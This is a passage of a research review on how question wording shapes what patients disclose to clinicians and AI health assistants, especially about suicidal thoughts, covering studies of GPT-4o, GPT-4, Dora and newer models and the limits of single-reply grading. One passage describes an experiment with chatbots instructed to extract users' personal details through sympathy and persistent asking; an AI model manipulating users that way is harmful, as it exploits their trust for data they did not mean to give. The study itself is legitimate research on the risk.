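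The doctors also returned to patients' earlier remarks. One man had complained about his medication and said he sometimes felt like throwing in the towel. His doctor later repeated the phrase without suggesting what it meant. The patient said he meant that he would stop taking the pills, and the doctor checked that she had understood him. In a psychiatric visit described earlier, Mrs Day said she would "like it all to stop sometimes", and her psychiatrist suggested what she meant. The hospice doctor's approach seems better because the patient could explain the phrase in his own way. He was not talking about death, but a doctor still needs to know that a patient is thinking of stopping his medication.

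When open invitations did not lead to talk about dying, the doctors sometimes became more direct. One summarised the signs that a patient's illness was advanced and asked, "do you worry about what's coming?" The patient first said no, but went on to talk about his prognosis. Another patient, asked whether he ever wondered what would happen if no treatment worked, also began with a "no" and later spoke about the possibility of dying. In the outpatient study, many of the psychiatrists changed the subject once a patient said no to having suicidal thoughts. The hospice conversations show that patients may add a lot after a "no" if the doctor gives them time.

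The doctors did stop asking when a patient clearly wanted them to. A man with a tumour in his digestive tract answered several questions about his worries by talking about his back pain. When the doctor asked what he thought was happening with the disease, he said he tried to shut his mind off it and did not want to talk about it. She accepted this and began to end the consultation.

These results seem to conflict with the review by Parry and colleagues, who concluded that open "fishing questions" rarely lead patients to talk about illness and death, but the questions were different. The earlier studies mostly examined broad openings such as "are there any issues you'd like to discuss?" The hospice doctors asked about thoughts connected with a particular pain or fear, and tried again with a narrower question when the first one failed. A patient can answer a broad opening with almost anything,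 so it gives the doctor much less to follow up.

Even so, nobody can calculate a success rate from the hospice study. Pino and colleagues started with the 14 consultations in which the end of life came up and looked for what had led to it. The doctors may have asked similar questions in the other 23 without the subject coming up. The 14 consultations also lasted 48 minutes on average, and hospice patients may expect to discuss dying. A GP with ten minutes could still repeat a patient's phrase back to them, but would have less time to wait for a second answer.

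### Few studies measure what happens afterwards

Ekberg and colleagues' first recommendation is that clinicians find out the patient's view before offering their own. Their review found clinicians doing this in hospices, cancer clinics and intensive care, which suggests that the practice is not limited to one kind of conversation. But they counted how many studies described a practice, not how many patients it helped, and they did not grade the studies' quality because they thought grading was unsuitable for this kind of research. Their advice to be clear about uncertainty is based on only two studies.

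Most of this research also ends with the consultation. Recordings can show that a patient voiced a fear after a particular question, but not whether the patient was glad to have done so or felt better afterwards. Trials do not necessarily fill this gap. *Is it possible to improve residents breaking bad news skills?* (2010) tested a training programme using a randomised design and simulated patients, and judged its effect by how long doctors spent on each phase of the conversation and how precisely they gave the diagnosis.

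One study connected recorded talk with how real patients felt. Parry and colleagues report that Robinson and colleagues found patients less hopeless after their consultations than before. This drop in hopelessness was associated with patients stating what treatment they preferred and with doctors giving good or hopeful news. Doctors have more hopeful news for patients who are less ill, so how doctors deliver the news may not explain the whole effect.

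The result still complicates the advice to hold back good news, since hope may help patients even when it cuts short a conversation about their fears. But a doctor can pause after the bad news to let the patient respond, and then offer the hopeful news.

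## Do people answer a machine as they answer a clinician?

Almost everything known about how a clinician's wording affects disclosure comes from conversations between people. It applies to assistants only if users answer a machine's questions in much the same way. The best evidence on whether they do comes from recordings of patients talking to machines, but few such recordings exist so far.

### Dora's calls

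Patients gave very short answers to early versions of Dora, the telephone assistant that calls them after cataract surgery. *Educating Dora* (Brandt, Hazel and colleagues, 2024) compared Dora's calls with equivalent calls by clinicians and found that patients answered Dora later and more briefly. They also changed their habits during the call, including how they took turns, because the system did not behave as they were used to. Brandt and colleagues argued that patients were adjusting to how much they trusted the system to keep up a normal conversation.

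*Empathy as interactional accomplishment in clinical interactions with a conversational agent* (Hazel, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) includes ten of these early openings. Typically, Dora asked "How are you feeling today?" and the patient waited more than a second before saying "good". Between two people, a gap that long would suggest that the "good" was reluctant. These patients were more likely making sure that Dora had finished. If a clinic treated every delayed "good" as a possible sign of trouble, it would have to follow up with nearly every patient.

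Patients said more in calls with later versions. One answered "okay. apart from dry eyes?" and another "not too bad at all. thank you?" A third asked Dora how it was. Patients' voices now tended to rise at the end of an answer, as if they expected the conversation to continue. Hazel and colleagues conclude that patients had begun to treat the question as a social one.

Hazel and colleagues acknowledge that this change can't be attributed to wording, because the developers had changed Dora's voice, response delay, language model and prompts together. They also chose their examples to illustrate a pattern and didn't count how common it was, and some of the callers were testers, not patients.

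Eight of the ten early openings ask how the patient is "feeling", while all three later examples that include the question use "doing". People tend to hear "feeling" as a question about a known condition, so "doing" may invite a more sociable answer. One of the two early patients who heard "doing" also said thank you. The later patients were no quicker to answer, with gaps of 1.2 to 1.7 seconds.

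Of the later answers, only the one about dry eyes gave the clinic any information about the patient's recovery. Sociable answers could even make disclosure less likely, as when Robinson's patient said "Okay" despite having a severe sinus infection. If a more natural voice leads patients to treat Dora's question as a greeting, Dora will need to ask about their eyes next.

### Virtual interviewers in memory clinics

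*Developing an intelligent virtual agent to stratify people with cognitive complaints* (Walker, Christensen and colleagues, 2020) compared how patients at a British memory clinic described their memory problems to a neurologist and to a machine. The machine, a talking head on a laptop, played 12 recorded questions. It did not react to the answers, and patients pressed a button to hear the next question. Ten patients talked to it, and 12 others saw a neurologist. Half of each group had dementia, and half had functional memory disorder, in which people have real memory problems without an underlying brain disease.

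The neurologists worded their request for an example in many ways, partly to fit what the patient had already said. One patient volunteered so many examples that the doctor never asked for one. The virtual agent always said, "Tell me what problems have you had with your memory."

Patients fitted their answers to the wording of the question with both doctors and the agent. When a doctor asked one woman "could you give me an example", she answered "no", as if it were a yes/no question. Nearly all the patients who heard the agent's question about "memory" used the word "forget" or "remember" in reply. One man rejected the question's presupposition and told the agent that his trouble was confidence, not memory. With the agent, patients with functional memory disorder still described particular incidents in detail, while those with dementia gave vague or general answers, a difference that doctors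 use in diagnosis.

This is good evidence that a machine's wording shapes the form of an answer, but much weaker evidence that people confide in a machine as they would in a doctor. All these patients had come to the clinic about their memory, so they had little reason to hide the problem. Walker and colleagues also compared answers to only one question.

Breithaupt, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Designing and Evaluating a Conversational Agent for Early Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease*, studied 30 adults with suspected dementia at an American clinic. A voice assistant built on a language model interviewed them first, and a specialist interviewed them later that day or up to three months afterwards. Eighteen brought a spouse or other companion who could add to their account.

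The researchers first used mostly yes/no questions, and the first five patients gave mostly yes/no answers, with only brief examples. The researchers then rewrote the script in a clinician's style and left those five patients out of the analysis. The published memory questions still begin with one worded in a way that invites a "no": "Have you noticed any recent problems with your memory?" But after a "yes" the assistant asks for an example, and after a "no" it asks again about specific difficulties, such as misplacing things. This gives patients a second chance to mention a problem, which the psychiatrists in the outpatient study often did not offer.

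The assistant also waited up to five seconds before taking a turn, or ten after questions that needed a longer answer. Half the patients talked to a version that had the whole script from the start, and the other half to a version that received one topic at a time.

| Interviewer | Patient's turns (mean) | Words per turn (mean) | Length of interview (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 81.6 | 13.1 | 25 minutes |
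| Assistant, whole script | 47.4 | 31.8 | 39 minutes |
| Assistant, one topic at a time | 57.5 | 39.5 | 62 minutes |

Patients' turns were two to three times as long with the assistant as with the clinician, but this may not reflect greater openness. Patients seem to have said more to the assistant mainly because they talked to it for longer. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 1,100 words per patient with the clinician, 1,500 with the first version of the assistant and 2,300 with the second, or about 43, 39 and 37 words a minute. This calculation is crude because it mixes means with medians. Patients also always spoke to the assistant first, and people may give a shorter account the second time.

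Having more time still helped. Specialists did not discuss about 30% of 21 important symptoms, while the assistant missed 13%. But about one in six of the symptoms that reviewers judged present after comparing both interviews were not clear from the assistant's interview.

Breithaupt and colleagues think the companions may explain some of this. Companions spoke less often to the assistant and sometimes went along with a patient's account they seemed to disagree with. Many then contradicted it in front of the specialist. Some told the researchers that they hadn't wanted to upset the patient in an interview that nobody would use for treatment, but felt they had to speak up when the specialist needed the information. The patient was in the room both times, so embarrassment alone doesn't explain the difference.

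That matters for an assistant that asks about suicide. None of the 30 transcripts contained a report of suicidal thoughts, but the researchers had told patients that nobody would review the transcripts immediately, so a patient who wanted help that day had a good reason to wait for the doctor.

### The case for machines

Many researchers expect people to tell machines more because a machine can't think less of them. *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?* (Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues, 2026) summarises the experiments behind this view, including *It's Only a Computer*, a 2014 study of virtual humans by Gale Lucas and colleagues. In that study, people who believed they were dealing with a computer reported less fear of disclosing and worried less about the impression they made. They also showed their emotions more strongly, and raters judged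 them more willing to disclose.

Computer-administered interviews seem to support the idea that patients tell a machine more than they tell a clinician, but some of the difference may come from better record-keeping. *Evaluation of Prompt Design and Internal Reasoning in Chatbot-Based Medical History Taking* cites studies in which computerised history-taking produced better and more consistent data than doctors' records alone. Doctors don't write down everything patients tell them, so a fuller record doesn't prove that patients said more.

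The same problem affects Bian and colleagues' study of follow-up calls, which *Automated conversational agents for post-intervention follow-up* reviews. When a machine made the calls, 10.3% of patients gave feedback, compared with 2.5% in the control group. Some of this difference may reflect what was recorded, because a machine can keep every remark, while a person making calls all day may not write down a minor complaint about parking.

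The most striking result on suicidal thoughts is still from Obegi's review, which found that most people who had reported such thoughts in an app denied them on the phone soon afterwards. This suggests that people hold back from a human listener, but it does not show what they would tell an assistant that responds and asks for more.

### The case against

Alsaad and colleagues tested whether chatbots make people more open and found no sign that they do. They asked 373 people recruited online to imagine a mental health consultation that ended with the question "Do you ever see or hear things that others don't?" Everyone got the same script, but some imagined a doctor in the room, some saw a screenshot of a chat with a doctor, and some saw the same chat with a bot called MindGuideBot.

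Willingness to disclose averaged 4.78 for the doctor in the room, 4.23 for the doctor on the screen and 3.85 for the chatbot. People were significantly less willing to tell the chatbot than the doctor in the room, but the difference between the chatbot and the doctor on the screen could have been due to chance (p = 0.15). The abstract's claim that people were significantly less willing to tell chatbots than humans is therefore true only of the doctor in the room. People were also less willing to tell the doctor on the screen than the doctor in the room, so much of the reluctance may have been reluctance to type to anyone.

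Even the comparison between the two screens is doubtful, because many people who saw the doctor's chat seem to have thought it was a machine. When asked on a seven-point scale whether they had chatted with a machine, the group that saw the doctor's chat averaged 5.12, not far below the chatbot group's 5.92. Alsaad and colleagues blame a lack of trust in chatbots, which is plausible, but they did not measure trust.

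A bigger limitation is that participants in this experiment only predicted what they would disclose in a hypothetical consultation, about symptoms most of them probably did not have. Someone who sincerely says they would never tell a chatbot about hearing voices may do so at night when no doctor is available, and someone who expects to be frank may type "fine". *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) separately measured how willing people said they were to disclose things to chatbots and how much personal or sensitive material their actual messages contained.

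A German-led experiment came closer to measuring disclosure. According to the University of Würzburg's *Medical Information Provided to AI Is Often Incomplete* (2026), 500 people wrote simulated reports of an unusual headache or flu-like symptoms, some believing that a chatbot would read them and others that a doctor would. Reports for the chatbot were less useful for judging how urgent the case was, even when the writers really had the symptoms. They were also shorter, averaging 228.7 characters compared with 255.6 for the doctor.

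Both groups typed, so the medium can't explain the difference. The researchers suggest that people expect a machine to match them to a standard pattern, so they see little point in adding detail. But the participants were writing reports rather than holding a conversation. An assistant could recover some of the missing detail by asking for it, as the researchers recommend.

The two sides mostly studied different kinds of information, so they disagree less than they appear to. Few people are ashamed of flu, so it matters little to them that a machine won't judge them, while doubts about its competence still apply. A study from the University of Westminster and University College London, described in IET's *Patients more likely to discuss some health conditions with AI*, found that people's stated preferences also depend on the condition. They wanted a professional for severe conditions such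 as cancer, but less so for mild or stigmatised ones.

Suicidal thoughts are stigmatised, so a patient might find it easier to disclose them to a machine, but they are also severe, so the patient might still see more point in telling a doctor. The choice may depend on what the patient thinks will happen next. Someone who fears being sent to hospital may prefer a chatbot that can't send them there, while someone who wants help may not bother with it.

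### How the chatbot presents itself

How an assistant describes itself can change these expectations. *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel, 2025) tested a chatbot that introduced itself either as a friendly stranger who would forget the conversation or as a companion who would remember it. Each participant had two conversations on separate days, one about loneliness and relationships and the other about hobbies and tastes.

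When loneliness came first, people felt more comfortable disclosing things to the stranger than to the companion. When hobbies came first, that difference disappeared, and people enjoyed talking to the companion more. This fits the gradual approach practitioners used with young people, asking easier questions before the ones about self-harm.

But people can feel comfortable without disclosing more. Cox and colleagues counted the words participants typed but did not read the messages, so they can't say whether anyone told the stranger something they would have kept from the companion. The stranger also promised to forget, but the researchers kept the messages from both groups. A health service that keeps records could not honestly make that promise.

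*A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* reports that long-term memory in health chatbots creates a sense of intimacy and encourages patients to share information. This need not contradict Cox and colleagues, since remembering may help after weeks of use and still feel intrusive on the first day. Warren-Smith, Laban and colleagues (2025) found in *Knowledge cues to human origins facilitate self-disclosure during interactions with chatbots* that information about the people behind a chatbot helped users open up. This finding fits poorly with the theory that people talk to chatbots because no human is involved.

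Participants in *Chatbot-assisted self-assessment (CASA)*, a project to design a health chatbot for ethnic minorities, wanted the chatbot to begin by explaining who made it, what it was for and who could see their answers. They thought this would encourage users to answer more truthfully. It probably would for people who fear their data will be misused, but others may say less once they learn who can read their answers.

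### What typing takes away and adds

A typed conversation has no gaze or tone of voice, and its pauses are hard to interpret. *Evaluation of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation-Powered Chatbot for Pre-CT Informed Consent* cites research in which eye contact affected patients' view of a doctor's empathy more than anything else. The clinician loses signals too. In the emergency department, a woman said she would be okay overnight and then looked at the floor, which the clinician would not have seen in a chat window.

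Some of the techniques that help patients say more also depend on being there in person. A doctor who stayed silent got two more details about a popping ear, but a chatbot normally replies to every message, so it has to write something like "go on" instead of waiting. The hospice doctors who repeated patients' words about pain relied on rhythm and intonation. On a screen, the same words might look like a question, or like a machine copying its input.

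Findings about wording are the most likely to carry over to text. "Any thoughts of harming yourself?" favours a "no" on a screen for the same grammatical reasons as in a clinic. Like a spoken question, a typed one can presuppose something, cover only tonight, or combine self-harm with suicide. None of the studies of machines described here randomly assigned people to questions with "some" or "any", so the size of the effect in a chat is unknown.

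The advice about when to ask is less certain. Patients may say "no" to a late "Anything else?" partly because they don't want to take up more of the doctor's time. A chat user isn't keeping anyone waiting and can come back an hour later. The question may therefore do less harm at the end of a chat, although it still favours a "no".

Typing also gives people time to edit. A patient who says "It's just-" aloud and stops has shown that there was more to say, but in a chat they can delete those words before the assistant receives them. The extra time also lets people find words for thoughts they could not have said aloud. *Disclose with Care* (2026) describes an experiment that let people edit their answers after an interview with a chatbot, some of them with AI help in spotting private details. It reports that this improved the quality of what people disclosed. People may be more willing to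 write something if they know they can remove it, though in a conversation about suicide the sentence they remove could be the important one.

The written record also has mixed effects. An assistant can return to a user's exact words, as the hospice doctor did with "throwing in the towel", and the user can reread a confusing question before answering. But someone who shares a phone with a partner may worry about leaving a sentence about suicide on it. The evidence so far suggests that writing helps on balance, since people who had been suicidal disclosed more in writing online than in speech. Much of that writing was probably to other people, so the finding is better evidence about the effect of typing than about the effect of talking to a machine.

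Giving an assistant a voice restores only some of what typing removes, such as pauses and tone. Pauses can carry medical information. In *Speech patterns in responses to questions asked by an intelligent virtual agent*, Walker, Pevy and O'Malley (2024) studied whether pauses, along with the length and speed of answers, help to distinguish people with early neurodegenerative disease from healthy people. Breithaupt and colleagues' assistant could give patients ten seconds to think, but it turned their speech into text before the language model received it, so a flat "I'm fine" and a cheerful one would have reached the model as the same words.

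## How do current assistants ask about health, and what do users tell them?

A general-purpose assistant often answers a health question without asking anything first. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) collected 112 conversations that people had about their own health with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model given no special instructions. In 90% of them, the model's first reply contained no question.

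In *What's Up, Doc?*, Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025) studied 11,000 real health conversations with chatbots and found that 55% ended after one user message. People asked for information almost four times as often as they did anything else, such as describing their symptoms. A question and its answer make a complete pair, so someone who gets a full answer straight away has no particular reason to add anything.

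Mental health was an exception, because users often began by explaining what was troubling them, which gives an assistant something to follow up. But the conversations were with older models, and Paruchuri and colleagues left out any that the original datasets had labelled toxic, which may have removed some talk about self-harm.

### Asking before answering

Sayres and colleagues also built the Wayfinding AI, a version of the Google model that asks for context. In their main study, 130 Americans asked both versions a health question of their own, in random order and without knowing which one the researchers had built. Participants preferred the Wayfinding AI for its helpfulness, how well it understood their goals, how well it tailored its replies to their situation, and the relevance of its questions. The last result was almost certain because the ordinary version asked so few questions.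 When participants had to choose one assistant for a future topic, they showed no clear preference.

People who asked about the cause of a symptom had longer conversations with the Wayfinding AI than with the ordinary version, averaging 5.0 turns compared with 3.3. They often answered its questions with a new detail, such as that a rash was itchy and painful. With the ordinary version, users were more likely to ask for more information or change the subject. Asking for context therefore got people to say more about their symptoms, at least in the conversations they chose to share.

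Sayres and colleagues measured how people rated the assistants, not how much relevant information each one obtained. They also excluded questions about mental health, and people may not like being asked about their drinking even if they like being asked about a rash.

The two versions also differed in layout. The Wayfinding AI put its answers in a separate column, so that its questions stood alone in the conversation. The researchers had chosen this layout after two small interview studies. In the first, nearly all of the ten participants answered at least one of the assistant's questions. Only one in ten did in the second, where the assistant gave long replies and didn't always put its questions in the same place. One participant took them as "just questions for me to ask myself".

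Participants in the second study also brought a wider range of health questions, so long replies may not be the whole explanation. Still, a user can read past a question in the middle of a long reply without noticing that they have left it unanswered. Doctors rarely have this problem, because a spoken question usually comes at the end of a turn and the silence after it shows that an answer is due.

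The Wayfinding AI words its questions in ways familiar from clinicians. It asked one user who wanted to understand a test result, "Have you had any recent infections, surgeries or injuries?" This wording invites a "no" and covers three things at once. Someone who had a bad cold last month might say "no" because the mention of surgery made the question seem to be about something more serious.

### A psychiatric interview by GPT-4o

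In *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) at Johns Hopkins University looked more closely at how an assistant words its questions. They compared ten intake interviews by OpenAI's GPT-4o with six by psychiatrists and psychologists. In an intake interview, a clinician finds out why a patient has come and how much danger they are in.

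The patient was always a simulated user, a language model instructed to play a user in a test. It had one of two case histories, each including a safety concern such as a high risk of self-harm. It was told not to mention self-harm unless the interviewer asked about it directly and carefully.

| | Clinicians | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that opened in yes/no form | 34% | 77% |
| Questions that invited elaboration | 27% | 41% |
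| Background facts found | 39% (7 of 18) | 88% (22 of 25) |
| Interviews that identified the safety concern | 50% (3 of 6) | 90% (9 of 10) |
| Of those, interviews that obtained detail about it | 67% (2 of 3) | 33% (3 of 9) |

GPT-4o's two-part questions explain the apparent conflict between the first two rows. A yes/no question normally leaves the patient less room than an open one, but GPT-4o tended to begin with a yes/no question, such as "Have you ever spoken to a doctor about your anxiety", and then add an alternative, "or is this your first time seeking support?" Shi and colleagues used an LLM judge, a language model that scores conversations against a rubric, to decide which questions invited elaboration. It classified this question as doing so despite the yes/no opening.

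That seems generous, because "It's my first time" is a complete answer and means the same as "no". The second half of the question mainly makes the "no" easier to give, by letting the patient agree rather than deny. This does little harm when the subject is past treatment. But if an assistant asked, "Have you thought about suicide, or have you mostly just felt tired?", a patient could agree to being tired and never answer the first part. The 41% figure may therefore overstate how much room GPT-4o gave the patient to answer. With so few interviews, the gap between that figure and the clinicians' 27% could also be due to chance, though the difference in yes/no openings is too large to be explained that way.

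GPT-4o's handling of suicidal thoughts was more worrying. In one interview, it asked whether the patient had "any thoughts about wanting to harm yourself" or felt that life wasn't worth living. The patient said "not really", but added "I just get tired of everything sometimes" and promised not to do anything. GPT-4o then asked about concentration and making decisions.

GPT-4o's question combined two subjects, and its wording favoured the answer "no", like many of the psychiatrists' questions in the British outpatient study. The answer was as unclear as Mrs Day's, but GPT-4o, unlike her psychiatrist, did not try to find out what it meant. In six of the ten interviews, GPT-4o changed the subject after a disclosure without acknowledging it. A clinician who got a similar answer from the same simulated user spent six consecutive turns on it, moving from loss of pleasure to hopelessness and then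 to the means of self-harm. When the simulated user said it was hard to explain, the clinician asked again directly.

The percentages in the last row of the table make the clinicians look better than they were, because they count only interviews in which the safety concern was identified, and clinicians identified it in only half of theirs. Across all interviews, clinicians obtained detail about the concern in two of six (33%) and GPT-4o in three of ten (30%). GPT-4o's behavior after a disclosure is better evidence of a problem than the gap between 33% and 67%.

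GPT-4o's lead in finding facts may also partly reflect how the comparison was set up. The facts were items such as employment, children, tobacco use and family history, which suit an interviewer who moves quickly through a list. The clinicians had 20 minutes to type an interview that routinely takes more than an hour at Johns Hopkins. GPT-4o had no time limit, though it could send only as many messages as the clinicians did on average. A clinician who uses six messages to ask about suicidal thoughts has fewer left for everything else, and most health services would presumably accept missing some other facts as a result.

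Every message from GPT-4o included a question. The clinicians sometimes made a remark instead. In one case, a clinician said that the patient couldn't fight their way out of the numbness, and the patient disclosed more than they had in reply to the previous question. The hospice doctors who repeated patients' words about pain used a similar technique.

The study was a pilot with six clinicians, and it used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Newer models may well follow up on half-denials that GPT-4o missed. The study is most useful as a description of what can go wrong when an assistant finds the right subject but doesn't pursue it.

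### What happens after a vague answer

Li, Tauseef and colleagues (2025) found a similar weakness in an even older model, GPT-4, when they studied real patients in *A Comparative Analysis of Information Gathering by Chatbots, Questionnaires, and Humans*. They recruited 45 people with new symptoms in the waiting room of a walk-in clinic near Toronto and randomly assigned each to a fixed questionnaire, a GPT-4 chatbot, or a medically trained person typing as if they were a chatbot. All the patients believed they were dealing with a chatbot, and all three interviews were based on the same 15 questions.

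The researchers judged whether each answer was clear, detailed, informative and relevant. By this standard, patients' first answers were satisfactory 80% of the time with the questionnaire, 85% with GPT-4 and 85% with the hidden clinicians, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 and the clinicians often reworded the questions to fit what the patient had already said, but the study did not show that this improved the first answers.

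Follow-up questions made a clearer difference. GPT-4 followed up on 8 of 37 unsatisfactory answers (22%), and the hidden clinicians followed up on 22 of 41 (54%). When either followed up, the patient usually gave a satisfactory answer. By the end, 92% of answers to the hidden clinicians were satisfactory, compared with 88% for GPT-4 and 80% for the questionnaire. Only the difference between the clinicians and the questionnaire was statistically significant.

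GPT-4 was worst at noticing unclear answers, and let 19 of 20 pass even though its instructions told it to follow up vague ones. By contrast, when a patient told a hidden clinician that she was taking "the pill", the clinician checked that she meant a contraceptive and asked how long she had taken it.

GPT-4 also followed up inconsistently. Two patients answered "yes" when it asked about a personal or family history of mental health conditions. It asked one for more detail, mentioning privacy and explaining that the information would help with their care, and the patient named depression, anxiety and BPD. It thanked the other for sharing and asked if there was "anything else" to discuss about their medical history, and that patient said no.

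The second patient had disclosed something, but the doctor would learn almost nothing from it. Asking "anything else" tends to invite a "no", and here it also suggested that a bare "yes" had been enough. Two cases aren't enough to show that the follow-up made the difference, since the second patient may have had nothing more to say. But an assistant that asks for detail only some of the time will miss detail that some patients would have given.

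In another conversation, a patient gave "anxiety and depression" as the reason for the visit. GPT-4 said it was sorry to hear that and asked about specific symptoms. The patient listed several, including "don't want to wake up in the morning". Li and colleagues reasonably present this as an example of how sympathy may encourage disclosure. The phrase might mean only that mornings are hard, or that the patient wished to die in their sleep. A good interviewer would ask which, but the extract ends with the patient's answer.

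One of the 15 questions asked about tobacco, alcohol and recreational drugs together. Only half of the patients questioned by GPT-4 gave a satisfactory first answer, and follow-up raised this to 63%. Among patients questioned by the hidden clinicians, follow-up raised the share from 75% to 100%. An assistant can recover from asking too much at once only if it identifies which part the patient left out.

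### Open and targeted follow-ups in newer models

*ELICITED* (Zhu, Shi and Zhou, 2026) tested more recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Each of 11 models played an emergency department clinician deciding how urgently a patient needed care. Simulated users based on real hospital records played the patients. The researchers counted how many of the facts available to the patient came out over ten question-and-answer rounds.

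The models performed almost identically over the first six rounds, by the end of which each had obtained between 52.7% and 53.9% of the facts. By the tenth round, the range had widened to between 58.1% and 68.0%. Presumably all the models asked the obvious questions first, and then some ran out of useful ones sooner than others.

The models that kept finding new facts were not necessarily the most capable. GLM-4.7-Flash, a model anyone can download, finished first with 68.0%, and MedGemma, a small medical model from Google, reached 67.7%, compared with 66.1% for GPT-5.6 and 63.9% for Claude Fable 5. When all the models read the same finished conversations, Claude Fable 5 was the best at judging how urgent each case was, which suggests that getting information from a patient and using it are partly separate skills.

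GLM-4.7-Flash, MedGemma and GPT-5.6 also used more open follow-ups, which let patients raise things the clinician has not thought of. The other models relied more on targeted follow-ups on subjects such as medication. This suggests that open follow-ups help once the obvious questions have been asked, although a fourth model, gpt-oss-20B, reached 66.9% without using notably more of them. Zhu and colleagues do not claim that the type of question caused the difference.

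The facts that came out late were also fairly ordinary. The records listed about seven home medicines per patient, probably more than half of what the patient could report. Between the sixth and tenth rounds, GLM-4.7-Flash raised its coverage of medical history and medicines from 39% to 57%. A patient may need another chance to remember a blood pressure tablet, but usually isn't hiding it. Patients may hide suicidal thoughts, so a model that is good at completing a list of medicines won't necessarily be good at asking about them.

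*Chatbots for Data Collection in Surveys* (Jacobsen, Cox and colleagues, 2025) compared types of follow-up more directly, in an experiment where 64 people discussed stress caused by technology with a chatbot running GPT-4o. After each answer, the chatbot asked some people to describe what was happening at the time, some to give a particular example, some to clarify what they meant, and some to explain why they felt as they did.

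Asking why worked worst: it drew less specific and less clear answers than asking for a description or an example, and less relevant answers than asking for an example or a clarification. To answer "Why do you find it stressful?", people have to explain their own reaction, and many don't have an explanation ready. The question can also sound like a request to justify the feeling. People only need to remember something to give a recent example.

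However, the group that the chatbot asked for examples sent 228 messages in all, compared with 404 from the group it asked why. Participants could end the conversation whenever they liked, and remembering a particular occasion may be more tiring than giving a general opinion. An assistant might therefore do best to wait to ask for an example until the user has said something important, such as that they sometimes can't see the point of going on.

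Jacobsen and colleagues recruited each group through a separate advertisement instead of randomly assigning people from a single pool, so the groups may have differed in other ways. They also studied a subject that few people would want to hide. Even so, the study is more relevant to disclosure than most tests of medical assistants because it compared question types with real people typing about their own lives.

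### The missing experiment

No one seems to have published an experiment that changes only the wording of an assistant's question and measures what real users disclose. A simple experiment would have the same assistant ask some users "Any thoughts of harming yourself?" and others "Are you having thoughts of harming yourself?" The American trial of "something else" and "anything else" made this kind of comparison with doctors' questions. The closest studies of assistants all change something broader than the wording of a question.

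In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 502 people to chatbots that differed in their underlying model and in how they sought personal information. Some behaved normally. Others had instructions to ask for personal details in every message, to help first and then ask, or to respond with sympathy and stories about other people before asking. The chatbots that asked for personal details received far more than those that didn't ask.

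This shows that asking gets users to disclose information, but not that one wording works better than another, because each set of instructions changed the whole conversation. Counting disclosures also isn't enough, because some are false. Zhan and colleagues identified 40 people who gave definitely false answers, mostly by comparing the answers with details those people had already given the recruitment site. Of these, 33 had talked to a chatbot that asked without the sympathetic approach, and four to a sympathetic one. A health assistant that asks too bluntly could record answers that users made up to get past the question.

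Other experiments have changed a chatbot's overall manner. *Does Chatbot Language Formality Affect Users' Self-Disclosure?* (2022) reports that people who had to disclose sensitive health information thought a formal chatbot was more competent and appropriate than a casual one. But the style people prefer may not get the fullest answers, and formality affects every sentence, not just whether a yes/no question favors one answer. The experiment by Cox and colleagues with a forgetful stranger and a companion changed how the chatbot introduced itself, so it is even less relevant to how questions are worded.

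*Incorporating Different Verbal Cues to Improve Text-Based Computer-Delivered Health Messaging* (2024) reviews earlier work of this kind. In one experiment, people gave better answers to a chatbot that used active listening (showing that it had taken in what they said) than to one that gave generic responses. In another, people disclosed more to a mental health chatbot that disclosed things about itself. Both results concern what a chatbot says besides its questions, and they fit the clinical evidence that the reaction to an answer matters.

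No one has counted how often assistants ask questions that invite a "no". Shi and colleagues counted yes/no openings but not which answer the wording favored. Published examples suggest that wording that favors "no" is common. The Wayfinding AI asked about "any recent infections", GPT-4o asked about "any thoughts" of self-harm, and a sample conversation in *ELICITED* includes "Do you have any ongoing health conditions?" But a few examples can't show how often assistants use such wording when they ask about suicide.

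The case for changing how assistants word their questions therefore depends on an inference from what patients tell doctors. Wording could easily have a smaller effect with an assistant. Users who think a machine has no expectations may not be swayed by a question that favors one answer, and those who have already decided to disclose something may do so however the assistant asks.

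## What does grading a single reply miss?

Many tests of how an assistant handles suicide use single-turn grading, which scores one reply without observing what the user says next. The testers supply a message, the assistant replies, and a clinician or an LLM judge scores the reply against a rubric. This can catch a reply that is wrong, cold or dangerous. But when the reply asks the user a question, the test can't show what the user would have disclosed in response.

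### Fixed messages and live conversations

In the simplest kind of test, the assistant receives one message with no earlier conversation. Anthropic's *Protecting well being of users* describes such a test, in which Claude responds to a message about suicide or self-harm. The user discloses nothing beyond that message.

Other tests supply a longer history. In HealthBench, a health test from OpenAI, the assistant receives a conversation that ends with a message from the user, and a grader scores only the next reply, using criteria that doctors wrote. This looks more like a real conversation, but someone other than the assistant being tested wrote the earlier questions and the user's answers. Every assistant therefore learns about an overdose if the user mentions it in the third message, and none can find out if the user keeps it back.

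Two wordings of a question can get different answers only in a live test, where someone, usually a simulated user, responds to what the assistant writes. With a single message or a fixed history, the testers have decided what the user discloses before the assistant replies. Live tests are called multi-turn evaluations, but people also use "multi-turn" for tests with a long fixed history, so it is worth checking whether anyone answers the assistant.

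A fixed history can still test how an assistant responds to an unclear answer, which a single message can't. For example, a tester could give any assistant the exchange from the Johns Hopkins study that ends in "not really", which GPT-4o failed to follow up, and score whether it follows up. This wouldn't test how the assistant asks the question that leads to such an answer.

Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2025) point out in *VERA-MH Concept Paper* that each reply may look harmless while the conversation as a whole is risky. This is a different argument against relying on single replies, and a good reason to score everything the assistant says. But even a perfect score for the assistant's side would leave out what the user said back.

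### One mark for two different questions

Suppose a user writes that they have been sleeping badly and that everything seems pointless. Two replies express the same sympathy, but reply A then asks, "You're not having any thoughts of harming yourself, are you?" and reply B asks, "Are you having thoughts of harming yourself?" A grader using a rubric with the item "asks about suicide" would give both the same mark.

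The emergency department study by McCabe and colleagues gives a rough idea of what that mark could miss. In that study, the disclosure rate was 8% for no-inviting questions and 65% for yes-inviting ones. The table applies these rates, and those from the psychiatric outpatient study, to 100 users at risk.

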